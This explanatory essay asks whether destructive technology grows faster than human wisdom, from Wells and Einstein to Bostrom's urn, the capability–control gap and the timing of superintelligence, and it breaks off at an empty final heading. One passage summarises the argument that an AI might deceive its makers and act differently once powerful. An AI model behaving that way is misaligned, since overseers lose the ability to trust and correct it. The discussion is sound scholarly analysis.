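# Does destructive technology grow faster than human wisdom?

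## What the claim says and where it comes from

The idea that humanity gains the power to destroy faster than the wisdom to handle that power took its modern form around the First World War. Writers revived it after the atomic bombings of 1945, and others now apply it to engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap*, an online collection of such statements, uses the term "wisdom gap" for a large and growing gap between technological capabilities and people's capacity, alone and together, to use them well. The collection includes statements by presidents, popes and physicists, who do not all mean the same thing.

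### Three claims under one name

Someone who repeats the idea may be making any of these claims:

- *The growth claim:* destructive power increases faster than wisdom.
- *The danger-point claim:* wisdom has already fallen below the level that present powers require.
- *The catastrophe claim:* unless something changes, the gap will end in disaster.

The growth claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a quarry town needs two safety inspectors for the explosives it stores, and employs eight. Over ten years, its stock of explosives triples and it hires four more inspectors. The stock has grown by 200 per cent and the number of inspectors by 50 per cent, but the town now needs six inspectors and has twelve.

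A town that is short of inspectors would not necessarily have a fatal explosion. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent a year. If it never changes, the chance of at least one explosion is about 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty after that. If the town halves the risk every decade, the chance that an explosion ever happens is about 18 per cent. A defender of the catastrophe claim may reply that halving the risk is the "something" that had to change. That is fair, but the dispute is then about whether ordinary adjustment will reduce the risk or unusual effort is needed, and we can't settle that from the size of the gap.

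The town works as an example because both quantities can be converted into a number of inspectors. Engineers can measure a bomb's yield in kilotons, but nobody has a comparable scale for wisdom, so the two growth rates cannot be compared numerically. The most sensible reading of "faster" is that the wisdom people need rises faster than the wisdom they have.

### Power, wisdom and some other terms

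*Destructive potential* means the greatest harm a given actor could cause with the available technology, together with the number of actors who could cause it. Either can change without the other. A government that replaces its fission bombs with hydrogen bombs can cause more harm, but the number of actors stays the same. If someone finds a cheaper way to make an old poison, more people can make it, though the greatest harm it could cause doesn't change.

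*Wisdom* here means the capacity to govern power well. Its three parts are sound judgement, moral motivation, and institutions that turn both into restraint. One can exist without the others because they develop in different ways. A person can learn what a weapon does in an afternoon, but nobody learns to care about strangers that quickly, and people who do care still have to build institutions such as courts.

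Good judgement, good motives and sound institutions do not always occur together. A chemist may foresee exactly what a gas will do and make it anyway, out of hatred. A kinder chemist may store it badly. A third may be careful and kind but work in a laboratory where no colleague can overrule him on a bad day. A state can employ excellent analysts and answer to a peaceable public but leave the decision to fire to one exhausted leader. A state can also have strong courts that faithfully enforce a cruel policy. After the First World War, the novelist H. G. Wells thought that perhaps most people wished well to the cause of world peace, but confusedly, with no clear sense of what to do, and that few of them understood or cared what the new League of Nations was doing. If he was right, civilisation as a whole had the motivation but lacked the judgement and the institutions.

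Some authors use *consciousness progress* to mean growth in moral awareness and in the breadth of people's concern, not changes in subjective experience. The writer Rufus Pollock uses a similar term, "emotional-spiritual" maturity, in a 2019 essay excerpted by Life Itself. He contrasts it with humanity's "techno-intellectual" maturity, likens it to a small infant's, and thinks it has barely developed in a few hundred thousand years. As evidence, he points to war, everyday violence and poor self-control. These are good reasons to think that people behave badly, but they are little evidence of whether people behave better or worse than they used to, which a claim about development needs.

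The modern debate also relies on three technical terms. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed most people but let the survivors rebuild would not be an existential catastrophe. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field of thought. *Alignment* means that an AI system reliably pursues the aims its makers or users intend. If those aims are bad, an aligned system adds to destructive potential.

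### From Wells to Einstein

Wells gave the idea its best-known image. Near the end of *The Outline of History* (1920), his popular history of the world, he wrote: "Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe." That wording is authentic, but a longer version, which opens "Civilization is in a race" and later calls truth the greatest weapon, is doubtful. WIST, an online archive of quotations, lists it only as "also attributed" to him in its 2020 entry on *The Outline of History*.

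Wells used "education" to mean preparing the individual for the community, not more schooling in facts. At its core was an undogmatic religious training in service and self-forgetfulness, and he expected it to end in a federal world state. His account includes all three parts of wisdom. He also admitted the difficulty about units, writing that there were as yet no quantitative measures of education to show how much people had to learn or how soon they could learn it.

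Just after the line about the race, Wells adds that the world "progresses and will progress", though people seldom quote this part. He based this on the long record of history, noting that only five hundred years earlier the Aztecs had believed their empire could live only by human sacrifice. He was gloomier elsewhere. In *The Salvaging of Civilisation* (1921), he wrote that the Great War had revealed both an accumulation of destructive forces and a "profound incapacity" to restrain them. In a preface of the same year to *The World Set Free*, his pre-war novel about atomic bombs (reproduced by Project Gutenberg), he hoped for an outbreak of "creative sanity" but said he saw few signs of one.

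*Daedalus or Science and the Future*, by the biologist Haldane (1924), began as a talk to a Cambridge society in February 1923 and presented an attractive picture of what science could do for human happiness. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* that science gives people more power to satisfy their desires but doesn't change the desires, and he added a mechanism to explain the danger. He argued that an animal species in a stable environment reaches a balance between its passions and its conditions of life. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is scarce, but dogs inherit that hunger and overeat because they have plenty of food. Russell thought humans likewise inherit instincts of power and rivalry, and that industry had suddenly removed the limits on them. He considered "over-fighting" a serious danger for humans, unlike overeating.

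Russell thought organisation made this worse. The railway and the telegraph let governments and firms direct millions of people from a centre, but nearly always within one nation. Rival groups therefore became better equipped, while no comparable body formed above them. He expected that only a world government founded on force, perhaps under the United States, could solve the problem, and he wondered in his last sentence whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

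Russell's most lasting contribution may be a joke in which physiologists discover a substance that makes people benevolent. They could save the world by kidnapping every ruler on the same day and injecting them with it. But Russell wrote that the physiologists would have to dose themselves first, since otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. Anyone who hopes to improve human motives deliberately has to say who will do it and why they would want to. The rest of the essay is less well supported. The dogs are an analogy, and Russell judged collective passions to be "mainly evil" while looking at Europe six years after the war.

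Albert Einstein made a version of the danger-point claim in *Control of Atomic Bomb* in October 1945, but he did not expect civilisation to perish. He argued that atomic energy had made an old problem more urgent rather than creating a new one, because sovereign states with great power would go to war sooner or later, with or without the bomb. He thought an atomic war might kill perhaps two thirds of humanity, but that enough thinking people and books would remain to start again.

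The following May he wrote, "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking", and went on to warn of a drift toward unparalleled catastrophe. According to the *New York Times* report transcribed in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*, he sent this by telegram to several hundred prominent Americans to raise $200,000 for a campaign of public education. The line is genuine, but it was part of a fundraising appeal, which may account for some of the change in tone.

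Einstein saw the problem as more ethical than technical. In an interview with Michael Amrine, *The Real Problem Is in the Hearts of Men*, he said it was easier to denature plutonium (make it unsuitable for bombs) than to denature "the evil spirit of man". He wanted people's attitudes to change so that institutions would change too. He called the United Nations the only instrument available, and in a 1947 letter for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists he wrote that control could come only through the "aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world".

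Einstein did not say that our technology has surpassed our humanity, though the remark is often credited to him online. Lead Stories (2023) and PolitiFact searched for it, found no record of it, and identified the closest match in the 1995 film *Powder*, in which one character says the line and another responds with Einstein's name. Lead Stories did find that he had called the mechanisation of life the main cause of a deterioration in ethical standards. That is a stronger claim than saying technology grows faster than wisdom, because it implies that technology reduces wisdom as well as outgrowing it.

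### Von Neumann's argument from size

The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the most careful of these early arguments in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay in the June 1955 issue of *Fortune*. The essay is about the size of the earth and has little to do with virtue.

He argued that faster machines had mostly let people do larger things over larger areas in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits stay fixed. From the middle of the eighteenth century until the early twentieth, the industrial world could absorb the resulting tensions by spreading out and by merging small political units into larger ones. Then it began to run out of room. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe had become too small as military units. With nuclear weapons, he feared, a minor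 invention could decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure. The crisis came from a mismatch between technologies with worldwide effects and political institutions with borders, so it did not depend on anyone being wicked or making a mistake.

Von Neumann thought that banning the worst technologies was a "pseudosolution". Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can keep them apart for long; even military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. A ban would have to bind the whole world, and if an authority capable of enforcing it existed, the world's political problems would already be solved. He also thought prohibition was contrary to the spirit of the industrial age. The enforcement argument is strong against a permanent, universal ban but much weaker against delay, as von Neumann partly concedes when he allows that even a few years' gain may be important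 in military matters.

Abolishing war appealed to him more, but he doubted that the feeling behind it would last, because the revulsion after 1918 had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He gave no recipe and named only the human qualities required, "patience, flexibility, intelligence". His most hopeful answer was that the species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". So the writer with the most developed account of the gap did not think it had to end in catastrophe.

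His forecasts have a mixed record, and he had warned that most first guesses about how technology would transform society turn out wrong. He described warming from industrial carbon dioxide decades before it became a political issue. He also thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would probably be able to control the climate deliberately, but neither happened.

### Sagan, Wilson and the present positions

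In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan extended the claim from humanity to any technological species. He suggested that each one gains the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to refrain, and that some do not survive the interval. He called this interval the *time of perils*. The phrase is now used for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a short period. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, has criticised this hypothesis.

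In *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), the biologist Edward O. Wilson describes a civilisation with "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and godlike technology". A well-known variant has "Paleolithic emotions", which is not the wording of that passage. Life Itself reproduces the passage, but the collection needs some care because it credits a 1970 address by Pope Paul VI to John Paul. Wilson adds an ordering to the claim, with evolved feelings changing most slowly, institutions somewhat faster and tools fastest. His description of institutions is the weakest part. Central banks, arms inspectorates and the United Nations may be inadequate, but they are not medieval, and judging whether such bodies have kept pace with technology requires evidence.

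More recent writers, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Toby Ord, have restated the claim with AI and engineered pathogens in mind. Proposed responses vary widely. Supporters of an *AI-first strategy* hold that a well-made superintelligence should arrive before other dangerous technologies mature, because it could help contain them. Others would prioritise *moral development*, meaning lasting improvement in people's moral motivation and judgement through education, culture, contemplative practice or biomedical means. Those who would slow or steer technology mostly favour *differential technological development*, which holds back dangerous technologies relative to protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Some critics reject the idea of a race between power and wisdom, arguing that the two are not separate quantities moving at measurable speeds.

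## The case that destructive power is outrunning wisdom

The argument has more steps than its slogans suggest. In full, it runs like this:

1. Discoveries last and build on one another, so each generation starts with more power than the one before.
2. Each generation has to learn judgement and concern for others afresh, and its institutions change slowly.
3. Some discoveries make catastrophic harm possible. They may put it within reach of more people, or give powerful actors a reason to cause it.
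4. Among enough people, or under strong enough incentives, somebody will cause that harm unless something prevents it.
5. Societies have mostly learned prevention from accidents, and they cannot learn from an accident that destroys them.
6. AI may soon speed up discovery without speeding up institutions.
7. So unless societies build up restraint before they need it, one of their own discoveries will eventually devastate them.

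Someone could reject the first two steps and still have to deal with the conclusion. If a future discovery is dangerous enough, people will need enough wisdom to handle it when it arrives, and how quickly they gained that wisdom will hardly matter.

### Discoveries last, but restraint needs upkeep

In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord (2020) says that human power has grown exponentially while wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", a contrast he credits to Carl Sagan. He traces this power to knowledge inherited from earlier generations. A steelworker, for example, can follow a recipe without repeating the centuries of trial and error behind it. A lone early human was unremarkable beside a lion or a gazelle, but people cooperated, and parents passed small innovations on to their children. Farming later brought millions of people into the same network, science gave them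 a way to discard bad explanations, and fossil fuels gave them energy.

Tegmark (2016), in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, gives a reason for progress to accelerate: people can often use a technology that is twice as powerful to design another that is twice as powerful again. Whether each doubling comes faster than the last depends on how hard it is. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years and each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling is no harder, it takes five years, and the one after takes two and a half. If each is twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels out the faster research, and every doubling takes ten years. If each is four times as hard, the second takes twenty years and the third takes forty. Discoveries build on one another in all three cases, but doublings speed up only in the first. Tegmark compares the process to Moore's law,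 the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which fits the second case. Steady doubling is enough for the argument because it is already very fast.

The second step, that moral learning starts again with each generation, is only partly true. It is most true of motivation, since a child born today inherits antibiotics and the theory of nuclear fission, but somebody has to teach her patience and concern for strangers. It is less true of judgement, because engineers write safety manuals that their successors read. It is not true of institutions, which carry over from one generation to the next. Tegmark himself describes how people added peer pressure, laws and economic systems when technology made their evolved compassion inadequate.

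Wisdom is harder to maintain than technical knowledge. Once physicists had published the discovery of fission, nobody could erase that knowledge. But a treaty works only while governments comply with it, and its inspectors need continued funding. A country can lose its independent courts within a decade, but it rarely loses its knowledge of metallurgy. So even if societies gain power and wisdom at the same pace, they can lose the wisdom more easily.

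### When the first accident may be the last

Slow learning did not matter much while mistakes were survivable. Tegmark's examples are fire, for which people later developed alarms and extinguishers, and the car, for which they later developed driving schools, seat belts and airbags. In both cases, wisdom lagged behind the technology and then caught up. He thinks learning from mistakes fails for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, because the first attempt to handle them may be the only one, so societies would have to work out the safeguards in advance.

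Car makers could learn from crashes because there were many and each killed few people. People can also learn from near misses with a very dangerous technology. Tegmark counts more than a dozen times when the world came close to accidental nuclear war, and each gave governments a chance to learn without fighting one. So this step in the argument is too strong if it means that nobody can learn from experience with powerful technologies. It holds where neither small accidents nor near misses resemble the disaster.

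Researchers disagree about whether AI is such a case. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) reconstructs two opposing arguments from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive gradually, so that engineers can improve its guardrails as they improved jet engines over decades. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a system might deceive its makers and change its behaviour only after gaining power, and that no test can rule this out. LeCun's comparison works if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. If Yampolskiy is right, a system could behave safely for years without giving engineers reliable evidence of how it would act once it had power.

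Warnings are also of little use to people who gain by ignoring them. Tegmark, following the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, blames this on bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, although everyone would be better off if they all changed together. In one of his examples, overfishing, a skipper who leaves fish in the sea loses them to another boat, so he keeps fishing even though he knows the stock is collapsing. He has the judgement to stop, and perhaps the motivation, but there is no institution to restrain the other boats.

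Ord tries to quantify the danger. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be much lower. Ord thinks human power first threatened the whole species in 1945. He puts the chance of humanity "ending its story" at about 1 per cent for the last century and one in six for this one. If the risk stayed at one in six, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten more centuries.

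The low figure for natural risk follows from the record of survival. The other two are Ord's judgement, and he says that nobody can give precise figures for something that has never happened. His estimate of one in six already includes his view of how well people will govern their technology, so it isn't independent evidence that they govern it badly. Ord thinks humanity will need technology to achieve most of its potential, and he asks for more prudence and patience in handling it.

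### A century of change in a few years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI capable of accelerating research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years, which would suddenly widen the gap between destructive power and wisdom. If institutions kept working at their old speed, they would have to make a century's worth of difficult decisions in those few years.

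The United States sent its first submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol in 1960, fifteen years after Hiroshima. If research and production had been ten times faster, that would have taken eighteen months. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, twenty-three years after the bombing. If diplomats had still needed twenty-three years, weapons would have advanced by the equivalent of 230 years before anyone signed.

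Institutions are likely to be slow because voters choose governments at fixed intervals, legislatures need time to hear objections, and rival states learn to trust each other by watching each other's actions over years. Faster computers don't shorten any of these processes by themselves, though AI might help people with some of the work.

The same point applies to technology, however. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that experiments, hardware production, budgets and decisions within organisations can all hold up a project even when AI finishes individual tasks faster. Suppose a ten-year weapons project has five years of design and five years of building and testing. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half years, which is less than twice as fast. A compressed century is most plausible for technologies that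 people can develop mainly in software, and the claim needs further argument for those that depend on factories or slow experiments.

### Bostrom's urn

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

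In Bostrom's story, Szilard can't keep the secret. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without giving a reason, few will listen, and if he gives the reason, he spreads the idea. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would try to guess why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Many cities would soon be destroyed, and the authorities would be raiding homes and executing people for owning banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

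Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck. A long run of safe draws is some evidence that black balls are rare, but weak evidence about inventions quite unlike the earlier ones.

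The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- *Limited preventive policing.* States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
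- *Limited global governance.* States have no reliable way to solve problems that require worldwide cooperation, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is much lower than existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity would always recover. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

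He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- *Type 0, "surprising strangelets".* A physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Nobody intended harm, and the scientists would have gone ahead even if the whole world had coordinated, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the risks.
- *Type 1, "easy nukes".* A weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it.
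- *Type 2a, "safe first strike".* Submarines become easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so neither nuclear power can count on being able to retaliate. Whichever side attacks first survives, and each has reason to fear that the other will.
- *Type 2b, "worse global warming".* The climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C. No single emitter does much damage, but all of them have ordinary reasons to keep emitting.

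Bostrom says that the calculated chance of a strangelet disaster is negligible, but the calculation could contain a mistake. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute. In 1942, Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues had correctly calculated that it would not.

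Preventing these disasters requires different parts of wisdom. Better judgement might prevent a strangelet disaster, but kinder scientists would make the same error. In the first-strike and warming cases, people with ordinary motives cause the disaster, and institutions that change their incentives would help most. Only "easy nukes" depends on unusually bad motives, and there the average person's motives matter less than those of the worst few. Bostrom lists four possible responses: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, policing much more effectively and governing globally. He sees only limited promise in the first two.

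The urn argument also doesn't require power to grow faster than wisdom. Even if invention slowed down, people would eventually draw a black ball if one was within reach, and they would need to have left the semi-anarchic condition by then. A defender of the hypothesis still has to show that a black ball exists and that no protective technology will arrive in time to neutralise it. Bostrom allows for such protection when he says that vulnerabilities can close as well as open.

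### The arithmetic of many hands

In the "easy nukes" case, Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, an extortion plot or curiosity. He doesn't give a figure, but for illustration, suppose that each person who has a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance, *p*, of using it in a given year. The chance that one person refrains is 1 − *p*. If *N* people have the weapon, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one use is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which rises as *N* grows.

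| People who have the weapon | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | more than 99.99% |

Nobody in the table becomes more wicked from one row to the next. The risk rises only because more people have the weapon.

The formula assumes that people act independently. Instead, all million might act only on the order of a shared leader, who has a one-in-a-million chance of giving that order in a year. Each person would be as likely to act as before, but the chance of any use would fall from 63 per cent to one in a million. If the order did come, a million people would act at once. Real cases lie between these two. Bostrom expects imitation, because the first attack would make the idea familiar everywhere. Imitation wouldn't change the chance of the first attack, but it would increase the number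 that followed.

Using a single value of *p* is another simplification, because the people who gain access to a weapon are rarely a random sample of humanity. A laboratory that screens its staff may keep out some people who would misuse its materials. Someone who learns a technique in order to kill people is far more dangerous than average. An attempt to use a weapon can also fail.

One use isn't always enough to reach Bostrom's threshold, either. If a million people each had a bomb that could destroy a city, they would use about one a year at these odds, which would be horrifying but well short of the threshold. Hundreds of uses a year would require hundreds of millions of people to have the bomb. A pathogen that could kill billions from a single release would reach the threshold the first time someone used it. Bostrom similarly thinks that if five semi-skilled people could build a small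 nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make such a pathogen with the same effort, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The calculation also puts destructive power and wisdom on a common scale, which is rarely possible, by measuring how each affects the yearly risk. When the chances are small, that risk is roughly *N* times *p*. If the number of people with access grows by 20 per cent a year, *p* has to fall by about 17 per cent a year to keep the risk constant. Moral progress, better mental health care and effective policing could all lower *p*. But nobody has a good way to estimate *p* for weapons that people have never used, and a tenfold error in *p* changes the estimated risk as much as a tenfold change in the number of people.

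### A formula for the gap

For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki write the idea as a subtraction:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI is the ability of AI systems, at time *t*, to do things that have serious consequences. *C*_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. *G*, the *capability–control gap*, increases if capability grows faster than control.

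That last statement is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki say it is not evidence that capability is outpacing control. As with power and wisdom, the two quantities have no agreed scale. Scoring both from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, since a 0.7 for capability and a 0.7 for control would still measure different things. To compare them, we would have to express capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards. Even then, a single control score could mislead, because it would rise if a company improved its monitoring and staff training but left one critical system open to attack.

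They also warn that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, as the quarry town with spare inspectors shows. Control may be inadequate even when the gap isn't widening, since a steady gap may have been unsafe from the start and a narrowing one may remain unsafe for years.

Their comparison of two time intervals may be more useful because, unlike *G* on its own, it gives an inspector something to measure in ordinary units. One interval is the usual time between important changes to an AI system, and the other is the time needed to assess a change and respond to it. Suppose a company makes an important change every three months but needs eight months to assess each one. By the time it has assessed the first change, it has made two more. This needn't be dangerous if existing restrictions cover the changes, or if the company holds each one back until the assessment is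 complete.

### How often people make the argument

Truong and colleagues offer a rough count of how often the argument appears in public debate about AI. Two language models separately broke down what guests said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and its supporting premises, and a third model compared and combined the results. The September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493, and people checked 200 of the chains.

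One group of chains in that version is labelled "Runaway technology outpaces human control". The speakers argue that technical knowledge is growing faster than wisdom, oversight and foresight, and that powerful tools are reaching people who lack the motives or ability to use them safely. They think this makes accidents or abuse more likely and may eventually cause civilisation to collapse. The group contains 11 chains from 10 speakers, compared with 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in the whole set. Another nine chains, from nine speakers, make the narrower argument that AI is advancing faster than safety work and public understanding. The idea that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity is more common than either, with 14 chains from 12 speakers.

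So the argument is familiar among these guests, but most of the pessimists' conclusions rest on other grounds. The count is weak evidence of wider opinion because Fridman chooses his guests, about 88 per cent of whom were men in the paper's earlier version. The researchers also kept only conclusions about AI, so they would have left out a guest who made the same argument about nuclear weapons alone. And the models filled in premises that speakers had left unstated, in almost 96 per cent of chains in the earlier version.

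Truong and colleagues also paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the earliest point where each pair disagreed. Across 7,477 pairs, about 40 per cent of these first disagreements concerned causes, such as whether designers can control an advanced system's goals. Another 26 per cent concerned forecasts, 19 per cent facts, and only 11 per cent values.

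## The case for building superintelligence first

The idea behind the AI-first strategy is that if people learn restraint too slowly, they might build a superintelligence that could restrain them sooner. It would have to be aligned and arrive before the technologies that people wanted it to contain. It would not have to make anyone kinder, though some supporters hope that it would also improve people's moral judgement.

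### Why the order might matter

Bostrom made the argument in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that scientists will sooner or later develop superintelligence, engineered pathogens and advanced nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule), and that each could cause an existential catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence could help people survive the arrival of the other two, whereas people who survived nanotechnology first would still face the risk from superintelligence.

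The book lists asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics among the threats a superintelligence could defend against. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds that it could advise on the likely results of very large decisions, help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. In terms of Bostrom's urn analogy, a superintelligence might supply the policing and global coordination that the semi-anarchic default condition lacks.

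The order in which technologies arrive can change the total risk. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe when it arrives, and superintelligence a 20 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks, and the chance falls to 72 per cent (90 per cent of 80 per cent).

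But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it comes first or second. If developers rush to build it before nanotechnology, they have less time to work on alignment. If this raises the AI risk from 20 to 30 per cent, humanity's chance of survival falls to 70 per cent, and it would have been better to face nanotechnology first. In this example, rushing is worthwhile only if the AI risk stays below 28 per cent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls the loss of time for alignment the main problem with "reordering".

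Some technologies would also be more useful before superintelligence than after it. McAleese gives the example of genetically enhancing human intelligence. He suggests that engineers might build a superintelligence by trial and error, but that aligning it may take foresight and mathematical ability, so smarter researchers could speed up alignment more than they speed up AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called in 2025 for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, but according to Bostrom, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses. On that reading, they disagree with Bostrom mainly about when to build it and what should come first.

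### Risks people meet once and risks that build up

To decide how much hurry is justified, we need to separate two kinds of risk. A *state risk* comes from remaining in a certain condition, and it accumulates with time. As long as nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2060 than by 2050. A *step risk* comes from a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the distinction, notes that people have a general reason to end state risks quickly, but no general reason to hurry or delay a risky transition.

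An engineered pathogen involves both kinds of risk. Inventing it is a step, and the inventors might release it by accident that week. If they publish the method, humanity lives in a more dangerous state, because somebody might use the method in any later year.

McAleese compares the sizes of these risks, taking most of his figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural hazards at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. McAleese calculates that state risks together add about 0.003 per cent a year. His own guess for AI is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. If so, a year's delay removes roughly 300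 times as much risk as it adds.

Both AI figures are very uncertain, and the steady fall of one point a year is doubtful, since researchers usually solve the easier problems first. But even if research progressed at a tenth of that speed, delay would remove about 30 times as much risk as it added. Asteroids and nuclear war are therefore poor reasons to hurry, if Ord's estimates are anywhere near right. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that he similarly judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low next to AI's step risk.

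The remaining danger comes from other inventions. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made risks another 1 in 30, and other human-made risks 1 in 50. Together these total about 8 per cent, compared with his 10 per cent for AI. McAleese concludes that it might be worth hurrying to build superintelligence if the other inventions turn out to be more dangerous than AI or are becoming so, and worth delaying it if they are not.

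### How long to wait

Suppose that everything except superintelligence carries a 0.3 per cent risk of existential catastrophe each year, and that a superintelligence launched today would carry a 20 per cent risk. If developers launch now, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of getting through. If they wait 20 years, it has to survive those years first, and the chance of that is 0.997^20, or 94.2 per cent. It then has to survive the launch. For the wait to pay, the AI risk *a* must by then satisfy

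0.942 × (1 − *a*) > 0.80

which means that *a* must have fallen below about 15 per cent. Twenty years of alignment research would have to remove about a quarter of the risk.

That condition isn't very demanding, and 0.3 per cent a year is a high figure for the background risk. It comes to about 26 per cent over a century, three times the 8 per cent that Ord's estimates imply for inventions other than AI. If we spread that 8 per cent evenly over the century, the AI risk only has to fall below about 18.6 per cent.

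This compares two dates, but developers could launch in any year. Bostrom summarises a model published by Binder in 2021 that gives a rule for the best one. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that a launch at time *t* succeeds, and *h* the yearly background risk. Waiting a little longer raises *p* but exposes humanity to *h*. The best moment to stop waiting is when the proportional rate of improvement in *p* has fallen to the level of the background risk:

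*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) = *h*

If the 20 per cent AI risk falls each year by a tenth of what remains, the first year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 per cent. That is a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent, against a 0.3 per cent risk from waiting another year. The gain shrinks as the AI risk falls, to 0.31 per cent in the nineteenth year and 0.28 per cent in the twentieth, so the developers should launch after nineteen years. By then the AI risk is 2.7 per cent, and humanity's overall chance of survival is about 92 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if they launch immediately.

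With a background risk of 3 per cent a year, even the first year's gain would be too small to justify waiting, and they should launch at once. Raising this one estimate tenfold eliminates the nineteen-year wait, and nobody knows the background risk to within a factor of ten. The rule can also give the wrong answer if safety research advances in bursts, because it may be worth waiting through a year of little progress if a breakthrough follows.

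### Humanity as a patient

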